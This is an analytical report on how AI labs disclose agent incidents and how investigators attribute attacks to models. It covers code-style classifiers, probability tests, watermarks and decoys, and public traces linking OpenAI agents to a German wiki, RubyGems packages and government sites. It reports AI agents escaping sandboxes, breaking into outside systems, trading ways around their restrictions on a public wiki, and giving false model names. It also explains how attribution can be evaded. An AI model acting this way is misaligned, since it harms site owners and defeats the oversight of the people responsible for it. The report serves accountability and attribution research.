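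So the September statement could still be true, but only because of the words "of similar or worse severity". Outsiders can't tell why the scan hadn't led Anthropic to the Philadelphia tip earlier. The transcript may not have been among the 481 million, which would be a failure of coverage. It may have been included but Claude failed to see anything wrong with it, which would be a failure of detection. Or the scan may have detected it and ranked it below the threshold, in which case the search worked as Anthropic intended.

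Anthropic's ranking is defensible because the company was judging severity "from an alignment and security perspective", and a bogus form submission is a much smaller security problem than a stolen database. A police department would use a different scale. A threshold based on actual damage also depends partly on luck. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, even though the model's behaviour would have been the same.

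It is also hard to tell where Anthropic drew the line between serious and milder cases. Most people would call it hacking to exploit a flaw and run commands on somebody else's server, and many serious intrusions start that way. Anthropic withheld details at the organisations' request, to protect them, so readers have to take its word that these cases were milder. A lab could make a search that finds nothing easier to interpret by publishing its reporting criteria beforehand. For example, it could say that it will report any unauthorised access to an outside system, whatever the damage. In September, Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process with clear criteria for what it reports and when.

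Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This implies that, in October, it wasn't yet confident it could detect them.

### OpenAI's growing list

OpenAI's account of its agents' activities also expanded after its first disclosure. In July it described the attack on Hugging Face, and by October its later statements had added other agents and government websites.

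These statements also had limits, such as the phrase "at the level of severity or scale". The "or" makes it hard to tell which incidents such a statement excludes. An incident might be as severe as the one at Hugging Face but affect only one small victim, or it might affect hundreds of sites and do little harm to each.

Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites. According to KSL, OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until Reuters made it public, so the omission did not result from a poor search. Independent researchers then said the agents had used at least ten undisclosed sites, The Next Web reports.

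A company can only choose not to disclose an incident it already knows about. The wiki is therefore little evidence of how well OpenAI searches its records, but it shows that an incident can pass every stage of coverage, retention, linkage and detection and still not reach the public. Google's silence about Gemini's three break-ins had the same effect. An outsider can't tell a high reporting threshold from a search that misses incidents, because both produce a shorter list.

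### Publishing before the search is finished

Anthropic could reasonably reply that an incomplete report in July was better than a complete one in September. It published a week after starting its review. Waiting for the larger scan would have delayed public disclosure of the first three incidents by 41 days. Irregular's other clients might also have kept running tests in environments open to the internet. OpenAI, for example, learned of its own incident only after Anthropic's warning.

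This is a good argument for publishing early, but it doesn't excuse describing the results as firmer than they are. "We reviewed the runs that we have so far identified as having internet access" would have taken no longer to write, and the fourth incident would then have added to the July report instead of correcting it.

The July report also stated too confidently that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims", because they rested solely on what the model had said it believed. The September assessment also included damage found on closer reading. In one of the Opus 4.7 runs, the model had downloaded all the users' email addresses, read users' chat histories and probably deleted somebody's account.

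Anthropic published these corrections in far more detail than a company protecting its reputation would have chosen. Because it searched hardest, it now has the longest public list of failures in its own testing, while a lab that barely searched could truthfully report a shorter one.

Laws that require companies to report incidents don't solve this because, as The Next Web points out, the duty begins when the company knows about the incident. That same week, OpenAI asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model circumvents security controls. Under such a rule, Anthropic would not have had to report the January break-in during the seven months before anyone there read the transcript.

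## Recognising a model from its code, text and behaviour

Investigators who can't get a developer's logs can still study what the attacker left behind and try to work out which model produced it. Google did this with an attack program it reported in May 2026, a Python script that exploited a flaw in a popular administration tool. Its Threat Intelligence Group had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and turn it into an attack.

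The script contained many comments explaining the code as a teacher might. It included a severity score, apparently made up by the model, on the industry's standard scale. It was laid out like a textbook example, with detailed help menus and a tidy section for coloured text. Google also thought the flaw was of a kind that language models are good at finding, because it was a logic error that would not crash the software.

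These are signs of language models in general. Google described the formatting as highly characteristic of the data such models learn from, and Gemini learned from that kind of data too. Evidence that some AI wrote the script therefore makes it more likely that Gemini did. If investigators started with a 50% chance that a person had worked unaided and a 10% chance that Gemini had helped, ruling out the unaided person would raise the chance that Gemini had helped to 20%.

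Yet Google added that "we do not believe Gemini was used", and gave no basis for this. A quick reader could mistake the next words, "based on the structure and content of these exploits", for the basis, but they explain why Google was confident that AI had been used.

Google may well have had a good reason for its statement. It drew on Gemini's usage for the report, and it describes elsewhere what particular hacking groups asked Gemini to do, so it could have searched Gemini's records for distinctive lines of the script. Or it could have compared the script with Gemini's usual style, or simply not come across any sign of Gemini. These reasons would justify very different levels of confidence. The statement also doesn't cover Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models.

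Google had much stronger evidence for PROMPTSPY, Android malware described in the same report. The malware sends requests to Gemini's API and specifies the model by name, so nobody had to judge the code's style to identify the model.

### Style in code

To build a style classifier, researchers give the same tasks to several models and train a program on the answers to identify which model wrote each one. They then test it on answers left out of the training. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) did this with 32,000 C programs from eight models. Its classifier identified the right model out of five 95.4% of the time, and distinguished GPT-4.1 from the closely related GPT-4o 97.6% of the time.

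For *Code Fingerprints* (2026), Guo, Yang and colleagues collected 91,804 solutions to programming puzzles, written in four programming languages by versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen. The models' coding styles visibly differed. Claude tended to use long, descriptive variable names, Qwen wrote the shortest programs, and ChatGPT commented the least. But solutions to the same puzzle are also similar whoever wrote them, so the researchers trained their system to estimate the part of each program that the task dictates, subtract it, and classify what was left.

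On puzzles kept out of the training data, the system was right 98.4% of the time when the models had written comments and 92.7% when they had not. The drop was largest for Python, from 98.2% to 85.3%. These figures give only a rough idea of what an attacker would gain by deleting the comments, because the models wrote the two sets of programs separately. Google's Python script was an easy case because it was heavily commented. Deleting those comments would have removed much of the evidence that AI was used.

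These results probably overstate how accurate attribution would be in real incidents. A puzzle solution is short and comes straight from the model, whereas criminals test and patch their programs and combine code from several places. When Guo and colleagues trained the system on three languages and tested it on uncommented Python, which was not in its training data, accuracy was only 69.7%. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) lists attribution that survives deliberate disguise as an open problem. It also warns that models' coding styles may converge, which would make even model families hard to tell apart.

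*AICD Bench* (2026) argues that classifiers should identify model families because there are already too many models to identify individually. A victim who knew the family would know which developer to contact, but not whether the model involved was a product or an unreleased prototype.

### How probable a text is under a candidate model

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then choosing one. Anyone who can run the model can also feed it a finished text and read off the probability it gives each token. The usual summary is the average surprise per token:

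*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token *t* | all earlier tokens)

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and a low *L* means the text is predictable to the model. Small differences between candidates compound with each token. If one model gives every token a probability 1% higher than another does, a 1,000-token program is about 21,000 times as probable under the first model (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰).

*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes a test that a developer could use to support a denial that its model wrote a text. If model A wrote a long text, the text's average surprise under A should be close to the value that A's own writing normally produces. If another author wrote it, the average will usually differ. An investigator can therefore test whether A wrote the text without listing the other possible authors. The test can't distinguish A from an author whose writing has the same average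 surprise under A.

The main obstacle in an incident is the missing prompt. The probability of each token depends on all the text before it, including the attacker's instructions and the model's reasoning, and the victim has neither. If a difference of 1% per token can make one model look 21,000 times more likely than another to have written the text, a bad guess at the prompt could easily outweigh the real difference between them.

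The other obstacle is that outsiders don't have the weights of closed models such as Gemini. Google can run every version of Gemini on a suspicious script, but outsiders can apply exact tests only to open-weight models, as *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) did with DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGemma. Its tool, Anubis, tests whether most of a set of code samples came from the target model, allowing for clean-up such as reformatting. An investigator would need many programs from one attacker to use it.

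Researchers build stand-ins for closed models. *kNNProxy* (2026) built one for each of four older models from samples of their writing, and identified the correct source of a text 84% of the time. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapted a small open-weight model separately to the writing of each of five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama). Its method, ATLAS, attributes a text to the family under whose stand-in the text is most predictable. ATLAS limits each token's influence so that a single unusual word doesn't determine the attribution.

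Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on the oldest of four versions in each model family. On those versions, it was right 99.7% of the time on familiar subjects and 98.0% on unfamiliar ones. On the three later versions, its accuracy fell to 84.3% on familiar subjects and 74.3% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 72.0% and 65.3% for the best rival methods. ATLAS's results on later versions are the relevant ones for most investigations, since developers release new versions every few months.

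### Actions, and running the model again

An agent's actions, as well as its text, can help identify the model behind it. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents small repair jobs designed to bring out their habits. In some, a test failed temporarily, and in others, a test contradicted the instructions. On one simple bug, DeepSeek V4-Pro fixed the file and replied, Kimi K2.7 reread the file first, and MiniMax M3 ran the tests. The system computed 272 measurements from six such runs and picked the right model out of 24 between 91% and 99% of the time, depending on the agent software.

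Wang and colleagues designed their method for customers checking which model a service is running, who can set it any task they like. The victim of an intrusion can't do that, but can leave decoys for the intruder. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that release fake credentials only after the visitor has written something, such as a record explaining a planned change. Comparing the wording with samples from 15 models identified the right model in 45% of runs on one decoy and 54% on another. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time, so the wording is useful evidence, but anyone who relied on it alone would accuse the wrong model about half the time.

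The agent software can matter as much as the model. *Known By Their Actions* reports F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) as high as 96% for individual models used as browsing agents. Performance dropped to almost chance when the researchers changed the software around the models. Training on both kinds of software raised average scores to between 74% and 81%. An attacker who writes their own software would presumably cause a similar drop. Pasquini and colleagues' classifier, which used the prose in their decoys, was less affected, losing at most four percentage points with software it hadn't seen.

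Sometimes investigators recover an agent's log with no reliable record of which model produced it. They can then give a candidate model the same history, let it choose its next action many times, and count how often it makes the recorded choice. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) defines the quantity this would estimate: π(*a* | *h*), the probability that an agent takes action *a* after history *h*. The probability of a whole run is the product of these choices and the environment's responses. The responses are the same whichever model was acting, so they cancel when an investigator compares candidates A and B:

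(how much likelier the run is under A than under B) = Π π_A(*a* | *h*) / π_B(*a* | *h*)

An outsider's record of an agent's actions lacks its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), reasoning and plans, any of which could change the next action. Closely related models also make similar choices. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) measured how unlikely a further-trained model's actions were under the original model. The average score was 12.20, compared with 10.25 for the original's own actions, and the two ranges overlapped substantially. A single action is therefore poor evidence of which version was running, though a long series might be better.

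A developer should be especially careful about citing a failed replay to deny that its model was involved. Anthropic's research model backed off promptly in only 5.5% of the replays of its own run, even though the replays used the right model and history. At that rate, a lab that ran 20 replays would have a 32% chance of never seeing the original behaviour (0.945²⁰), and it would need 53 replays to reduce that chance to 5%. Outsiders can't run these replays on an unreleased model.

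### Marks that the developer adds

Developers can also deliberately watermark a model's output by adding a hidden statistical signal that someone with a secret key can detect. In a simple scheme, the software uses the key to split the vocabulary into two halves before choosing each word, then slightly favours words from one half. In unmarked text, about 50% of the words would come from the favoured halves, and the chance of finding at least 130 in a 200-word passage is less than one in 50,000.

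The scheme needs places where several words would do equally well, and code has fewer of these than prose. Guo and colleagues describe some code watermarks that instead insert redundant structures into the program. An attacker who tidies the code may well remove them. Wang and colleagues point out that changing individual characters can damage text watermarks, and that a mark may disappear when the model's reply becomes a tool call. Researchers have therefore begun to mark agents' behaviour, for instance by using the key to influence which of two equally good actions an agent takes.

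The absence of a watermark supports a denial only if the developer marks everything its models produce, including the output of research prototypes, and the mark survives editing. Someone who stole the weights could also skip the marking step, which usually happens outside the weights. Google doesn't mention checking the May script for a watermark.

A fingerprint trained into a model's weights would also be in a stolen copy. Instructional Fingerprinting, one method Wang and colleagues describe, teaches a model a known behaviour, such as giving a particular answer to a secret question. The owner can then put that question to a suspicious service. This is useful for proving that somebody is running a copy of the model, but of little use to a victim who has only a finished script and no model to question.

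People can also imitate the habits that classifiers rely on. Wang and colleagues cite GhostPrint, a study showing that a provider can tune a weaker model to imitate another's fingerprint. Someone could try the same to incriminate a particular developer.

### When the right answer isn't on the list

Guo and colleagues' classifier can attribute code only to ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Qwen. If Google's investigators had run it on their script, it would have attributed the script to one of those four, even if Gemini had written all of it.

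This happens because such a classifier compares candidates only with one another. It scores each listed model, converts the scores to percentages that add up to 100, and reports the highest. Text from a model that isn't on the list will still resemble one listed model's writing more than the others'. That model may even get 95% when the match is poor, because the percentage only shows how it scored relative to the rest of the list.

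The usual remedy is to have the classifier return "unknown" when even the best match is poor. Wang and colleagues tested this by registering some models and keeping others back. Their system correctly identified 71% to 76% of samples from registered models, but it also attributed 12% to 15% of samples from unregistered models to a registered one. Stricter settings reduced these false matches to 2.5% but lowered correct identifications to 59%. An older method, LLMmap, falsely matched at least 90% of samples from unregistered models.

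A model that is easy to identify from a list of known candidates can still be hard to flag as unknown when it isn't on the list. In *Known By Their Actions*, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was on the list. When the researchers left it off, the classifier did worse than chance at flagging it as unknown on three of four sets of tasks.

Another approach is to return a set of possible sources at a stated confidence. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) does this to identify which models a given model derives from. If an incident report used this approach to narrow the source to three models, readers would at least know how much doubt remained.

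Outsiders could not have used a classifier to identify the OpenAI research prototype involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, because nobody outside OpenAI had samples of its behaviour. At best, a classifier might have detected a resemblance to OpenAI's public models.

### Models that take after one another

Training a model on another model's output, known as distillation, passes on habits along with abilities. Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on six models whose developers had said which model family they were distilled from. ATLAS attributed between 63% and 94% of each model's texts to that family. Two of the six were built on Qwen and Llama but distilled from GPT, and ATLAS attributed both to GPT.

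Ko and colleagues then tried widely used models with no declared teacher, giving ATLAS only GPT, Claude and Gemini to choose from.

| Model that wrote the texts | Family ATLAS named most often | Share of texts |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo | Claude | 93.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Claude | 85.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | Claude | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT | 90.6% |

This is partly because ATLAS had to pick one of three families. But Ko and colleagues also checked how often none of the three stand-ins predicted a text better than the unadapted model did. This happened for 68% and 75% of texts from two older models with no known connection to the three families, but for at most 0.4% of texts from the recent models. An "unknown" option based on this check would therefore hardly ever have helped with the recent models. Their resemblance to Claude may come from distillation, which Anthropic has accused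 several Chinese labs of, but Ko and colleagues don't assume so.

If an attacker used the open-weight GLM-5.2, an investigator who ran ATLAS on its writing with these three candidates would usually blame Anthropic.

Fine-tuning also complicates identification, because the altered model may no longer closely match the samples on file while still resembling its parent. Prompts seem to interfere less. When Wang and colleagues used instructions to hide or change what a model called itself, their system's accuracy on six models fell from 97% to 92% with one kind of agent software and stayed at 100% with another. They did not test instructions to behave like a particular rival model, which would be a harder challenge.

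### Asking the agent what it is

Pasquini and colleagues also set up their decoys to require an agent's model name before granting access. Most agents complied, and in 89% of runs the agent gave its true name at some point. But in 32% of runs it gave at least one false name. One agent running Grok 4.6 first identified itself as GPT-4o, gave its real name once a few minutes later, and used 69 different names or spellings in all.

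The false names were nearly always those of retired models, bare company names or placeholders, and hardly ever those of other current models in the study. On one decoy, 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, so finding that name in a log gives a victim almost no evidence about whether Claude was involved. The name of a current model is better evidence. Pasquini and colleagues identified the right model in 89% of runs by ignoring a list of common false names and taking the first plausible name that remained.

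An agent's declared name can identify its model only if the operator hasn't told it to give a false one. Pasquini and colleagues added a short instruction telling six models to give a particular fake name, and the agents used it in 92% of runs. The accuracy of their declarations fell from 95% to 8%, while the accuracy of identifying them from their writing fell only from 81% to 77%. The researchers suggest trusting a declared name only if investigators have writing samples from that model, and otherwise relying on the writing. This raised accuracy on the agents with fake names to 79%, but all the fake names in the experiment belonged to models without samples. An attacker who chose the name of a model with samples would defeat the rule.

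An agent's claim to be Claude is a reason to ask Anthropic to check its records, and an account name that mentions OpenAI is a reason to ask OpenAI to do the same. If an intruder claims to be another developer's model, that does not rule out either company's models.

### What a match is worth, and what a non-match is worth

Suppose one of 20 models wrote an attack program, and all are equally likely to have done so, so each has a 5% chance of being the author before any testing. A test for one of these models gives a match on 95% of the programs that model wrote and on 2% of the programs it didn't write.

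Suppose a developer tests 10,000 samples of code or text, 500 of which its model wrote. The test correctly matches 475 of those 500 (95%) and wrongly matches 190 of the other 9,500 (2%). Of the 665 matches, about 71% are correct. More than a quarter are wrong, even though the test detects 95% of the model's work, because the model didn't write most of the samples.

A developer might prefer to cite the same test in a denial. The test gives no match in 9,335 cases, and the model is the author in only 25 of those, or about 0.3%. That figure is low mostly because the model had only a 5% chance of being the author before the test. If other evidence had raised that chance to 50%, a non-match would lower it to about 5%.

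| Quality of the test | Probability of authorship after a match, starting from 5% | After no match, starting from 5% | After no match, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 95%, wrongly accuses 2% | 71% | 0.3% | 5% |
| Detects 74%, wrongly accuses 2% | 66% | 1.4% | 21% |
| Detects 50%, wrongly accuses 2% | 57% | 2.6% | 34% |
| Detects 95%, wrongly accuses 10% | 33% | 0.3% | 5% |

ATLAS achieved a detection rate of about 74% on new versions and subjects, and Pasquini and colleagues achieved about 50% from agents' writing alone. The wrongful accusation rate could reach 10% if one in ten possible authors wrote so much like the suspect that the test confused the two 85% of the time, as ATLAS did with GLM 5.2 and Claude.

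Attackers who edit their programs lower the detection rate, which weakens denials of a model's involvement more than accusations. The developer can also lower it, deliberately or not, by setting a strict threshold for what counts as a match. A non-match is therefore weak evidence that its model was not involved until the developer publishes the detection rate at the threshold it used, measured on edited programs from its own recent models.

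Even a perfect test would apply only to the script. Google believed that AI had helped to find the flaw as well as to exploit it, and one model could have found the flaw before another wrote the script. To rule out Gemini's involvement in finding the flaw, Google would have needed to check its records of what people had asked Gemini.

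## Attributing agents from public traces, without the lab's records

Classifiers are little help with an unreleased model, but in September 2026, outside researchers attributed several incidents to OpenAI's agents without OpenAI's transcripts. They used records that other people's websites had kept and mostly published, such as a wiki's edit history, a software registry's list of packages, and the reports of services that scan or archive web pages. OpenAI confirmed some of the attributions.

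These agents left so many traces because they worked on the open web. They could apparently read websites but had few permitted ways to send anything. They got around this by using outside services, some of which publish a record of what their visitors do.

### Messages on a German wiki

On 4 September, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reported about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit. The agents had been answering questions that required looking things up on the web, and they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

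The researchers had gone looking for something like this after the Hugging Face intrusion. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the researchers asked the AI model Kimi K3 what kinds of software such agents might be able to write to, and its suggestions included early wikis. According to Willison's timeline, the agents made their first test edits to a wiki on 11 May and moved to DseWiki on 24 May. They made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, then stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July.

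*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message* (Nolan, 2026) reports that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. Names like these are weak evidence. Pasquini and colleagues found that agents often misname themselves, and even an accurate name would not show who was running the agents, since an OpenAI customer's agents could use the same name.

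The dates make it unlikely that a hoaxer chose the names to incriminate OpenAI. The accounts appeared in May and June, before the Hugging Face intrusion had given anyone a reason to look for stray OpenAI agents, and nobody publicised them until September. Names in later traces are weaker evidence, because by then a copycat would have known which names to use.

The researchers also noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI had looked at the wiki. They concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably found the message board and shut the agents down. The sudden stop is better evidence than the names, because whoever runs a group of agents can stop them all at once, which an outsider usually can't. But the visits could have come from an OpenAI web crawler, or from the agents themselves if they were running on OpenAI's machines. The agents may have stopped because their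 tasks ended that day, or because a moderator had been deleting their pages, although they had responded to earlier deletions by making backup copies. The burst in July shows that whatever happened on 22 June did not end all the activity.

Reuters, which Willison quotes, reported on 4 September that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet. The agents had stopped more than ten weeks earlier. Perhaps the employees who stopped them didn't tell those officials, or perhaps the researchers misread the halt. OpenAI has not said when it found out.

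### How OpenAI replied

OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own only after Reuters published its story. It described the incident as misalignment, similar to cases it had already disclosed. It also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents and said it was working on a framework. That is a fair description of the industry, but the company did not need a standard to tell the owner of a small wiki that OpenAI's agents were filling the site.

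OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Willison considers this denial "quite narrow", since Reuters had reported resistance from several people at OpenAI, only some of whom were legal advisers.

OpenAI also objected to the word "hacking". National CIO Review's *OpenAI Agents Break Out of Testing and Hijack German Wiki* reports that an outside expert had used the term for the agents' attempts to tamper with the website itself. The objection is reasonable for the great majority of the posts, because DseWiki invites anyone to edit its pages, but it is weaker for the tampering. The objection concerns what the agents did and doesn't cast doubt on whose agents they were.

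Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that the agents had reached 12 more websites. According to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*, some were obscure wikis two decades old and others were sites for storing text. Slade Byrd told Fortune that the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period covered by the original report.

The researchers think these agents were a separate group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had given this group web access, while the Hugging Face attackers had to escape from a sandbox. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion could therefore be complete without mentioning the wiki.

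### Two thousand software packages

RubyGems is a public registry for sharing packages of Ruby code. On 11 and 12 May, somebody flooded it with more than 2,000 packages, and RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) reports that the campaign also ran its own code on servers at RubyDoc, a documentation site. Security companies were puzzled at the time because the packages were collecting publicly available information from UK local government websites.

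In July, a security database listed one of the packages, oaitest1778473828, as malicious. OffSeq's *Malicious code in oaitest1778473828 (RubyGems)* gives almost no technical detail and names no operator. The package's name contained a clue, but it meant little until researchers could compare it with the wiki.

On 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) linked the attack to OpenAI agents in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. They state this as fact in the title but write "we believe" in the text. They had spoken to RubyGems and RubyDoc but based their analysis entirely on the public packages. They could not tell why the agents had chosen this approach, or whether an attempt to steal users' access keys had worked.

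Hundreds of the packages have "oai" in their names, fifteen give "oai" as their author, and one lists a contact address beginning with "openai". Coincidence can't explain hundreds of names, many of which begin with "oai", though one on the researchers' list, fooaid503724d, may just be "foo" followed by "aid". But programmers commonly use "oai" as an abbreviation for OpenAI's products, so a customer testing an agent built on OpenAI's API might well have picked the same names.

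The researchers also ran some of the packages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it rated them 100% AI-generated. They acknowledge that this result doesn't point to OpenAI. It doesn't quite establish that agents uploaded the packages either, because people also use AI to write malicious code.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, is most persuaded by the RubyGems attackers' resemblance to the wiki agents, which OpenAI had already confirmed were its own. Both groups looked for similar kinds of public documents and used some of the same tricks to fetch them. A comment in one package described it as a "malicious crawler" for January 2026 documents from Southwark, a London borough. Such documents would be of little use to a criminal but might help an agent answer an obscure question.

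The dates also fit. The flood of packages began the same day agents first tried to edit a public wiki, and a day before what Kitts and colleagues identify as the first post on the message board inside OpenAI's package server.

OpenAI was still investigating the report on 15 September, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). The researchers had made the investigation unusually easy, because OpenAI could now search its transcripts for hundreds of nearly unique names, such as oaibx7324267.

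Kitts and colleagues report that OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible for the attack. Willison suggests that OpenAI either could not find the attack in its logs or knew and chose not to say. OpenAI may also have already deleted the transcripts, which would have been four months old.

### Thirty thousand scans

Urlquery.net is a security service that opens a web address in its own browser and reports what it finds. The visit comes from urlquery, so the website receives no direct information about who requested it. Many of the reports are public, so anyone can look up what others have asked the service to scan.

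Transluce, a non-profit research lab, searched these reports for signs of AI agents. On 23 September, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, published about 30,000 scans that potentially came from agents, dating from November 2025 to September 2026. In three cases, the agents failed to get data by ordinary means and then tried to hack the site that held it. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library, on 25 and 26 May; Data USA, which publishes American statistics, on 28 May; and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, on 20 and 21 June.

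Cable and colleagues were more confident about some of these attributions than others. They attributed the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the wiki agents because the targets, tactics and timing matched. They did not attribute the attempt on the New Mexico library to those agents, although all three attempts appear in the same dataset. They were fairly confident that agents had been using urlquery since 6 March, but less confident that some simpler searches in November 2025, for theme park statistics and Thai government data, came from the same agents.

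Shared tactics can mislead, because agents from different developers may find the same way around the same restrictions. Another developer's agents could also have found the public tips on the wiki. Timing helps narrow down who ran the scans. Thousands of them used one technique, and this activity collapsed on the same day in June that the wiki agents stopped. Two unrelated operators who each stopped on a random day within the same three months would have only about a 1 in 90 chance of stopping on the same day. But Cable and colleagues found similar scans as late as 16 September, and the June coincidence is little help in identifying who ran those.

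On the day the study came out, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Australia confirmed an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal. Cable and colleagues believe this breach probably overlaps with the incident they had found, which supports their attribution to OpenAI.

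But the researchers had seen no evidence that any attempt succeeded. Unless the government was calling an attempt a breach, the public scans either missed a successful break-in at a site the researchers were studying or did not cover the site that was breached.

### Shared addresses at the UN's trade site

More than half of the scans in Transluce's dataset seem to have targeted UNCTADstat, the statistics site of the UN's trade and development body. In *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields*, dated 26 September, Rowan H-J (2026) counted more than 16,500 scans of the site between 13 April and 19 June and called it "highly likely" that OpenAI agents were responsible, though the title again omits the "likely".

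On 6 June, urlquery scanned the UN site's data on trade in plastics at 21:06 and 22:40 UTC. At 23:20, an account called PublicDataResearchAgentT93214 created a page on another small wiki, FractalWiki, listing the exact web addresses that the scans had used. Rowan H-J also had the wikis' access logs, which websites do not normally publish. The new page, along with other edits and searches about the UN site, came from 54 IP addresses belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Edits on DseWiki that were part of the activity OpenAI confirmed had also come from 45 of those addresses.

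Microsoft rents Azure addresses to anyone, so a single address is weak evidence of who used it. An overlap of 45 addresses is strong evidence of a connection, because Microsoft has millions of them and two unrelated customers would almost never share that many by chance. They might share them if both sent their traffic through the same relay, or if the cloud service gave several customers a common pool of outgoing addresses. Microsoft could presumably check its customer records to rule this out.

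However, the addresses belong to the visitors who edited and searched the wikis, not to whoever requested the scans. The list of URLs on the FractalWiki page connects the two. Somebody else could have copied the list from urlquery's public reports, though it is hard to see why anyone would do so within 40 minutes. The page also covers only one evening in June. To attribute scans from April to the same agents, Rowan H-J has to rely on similar methods and on labels such as CHATGPTTEST1 and OAI_META_1312, which are open to the same doubts as the package names.

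### A question from Google's benchmark

On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website that publishes civil rights data about schools. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, found the requests in Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that the agents had used to fetch pages. One group of requests included a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack the site. The department said it had observed no impact on its services.

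The researchers concluded that the agents were probably trying to answer a question from DeepSearchQA, a set of difficult web search questions published by Google. The question asks which of four southern states had the most school counsellors in 2017–18, relative to the number of students reported as victims of racial harassment or bullying. The requests used the website's codes for that school year, that kind of bullying and those four states. A researcher studying bullying might want the same figures, but would have little reason to request them 200,000 times in a day.

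The match is very good evidence of which task the agents were doing, but almost no evidence of who gave it to them. Google wrote the question, but anyone can download the benchmark, and developers routinely test their models on one another's benchmarks. Agents run by Google, OpenAI or a graduate student would all have needed the same figures from the same page.

The case for OpenAI therefore depends on other clues. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those used the codes that fit Google's question. The example that Cable and colleagues give is oai17816834089056622. Its first ten digits appear to be a time, written as computers often store it, in seconds since the start of 1970. They come to 08:03:28 UTC on 17 June, and the archive saved the page 17 seconds later. So nobody added the tag afterwards to incriminate OpenAI. (The number in oaitest1778473828,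 the RubyGems package, works out in the same way as 04:30 UTC on 11 May, the day the flood began. Many programmers label things like this, so the shared format is only a weak link between the two incidents.)

The tags have a plausible innocent explanation. A university or company comparing several developers' models on DeepSearchQA might label each model's requests, and "oai" would be an obvious label for OpenAI's. In that case, an OpenAI model would have been involved, but OpenAI would not have been operating it.

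The tags also cover only about 5% of the requests, and the published address of the attempted hack has no tag, so the attempt is linked to OpenAI only by its resemblance to other requests. Two operators could have been working on the same public question that day, one using OpenAI's model and the other trying to break in. That would be quite a coincidence, particularly since 17 June fell in the busiest week on DseWiki.

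News coverage a day later already omitted some of these distinctions. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, referred to reports that OpenAI's agents had "hacked" the department.

### Declining to attribute

Cable and colleagues describe a second case in the same study. On 28 May and 9 June, the Portuguese archive recorded 899 requests to the search service of Library and Archives Canada, apparently for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of them were hacking attempts, which seem to have failed. The researchers write, "We do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI". They then list what the attempts had in common with activity they had attributed to OpenAI. Both used the same archive, sought obscure facts, and probed the site for weaknesses.

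The researchers are firm about what happened and tentative about who did it, and they give their reasons so that readers can judge the resemblance for themselves. This is good practice. They also didn't treat a probable attribution to OpenAI as established, though most readers would have accepted it after three weeks of discoveries about the company. Doing so would have set a precedent for the next attribution.

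The wording could still be more informative. "Not confidently" might mean a probability of 30% or 80%, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the researchers had cleared OpenAI. The researchers could have given a rough range and named the evidence that would change their minds. An "oai" tag, for instance, would have been weaker evidence here than at the Department of Education, because in library systems those letters often stand for the Open Archives Initiative, which sets standards for sharing catalogue records.

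The table shows how well each kind of clue identifies OpenAI as the operator, and which further record could confirm or rule that out.

| Clue | Weight | Main explanation that remains | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that looks AI-written | Almost none | Any developer's model wrote it | The transcript in which a model wrote the code |
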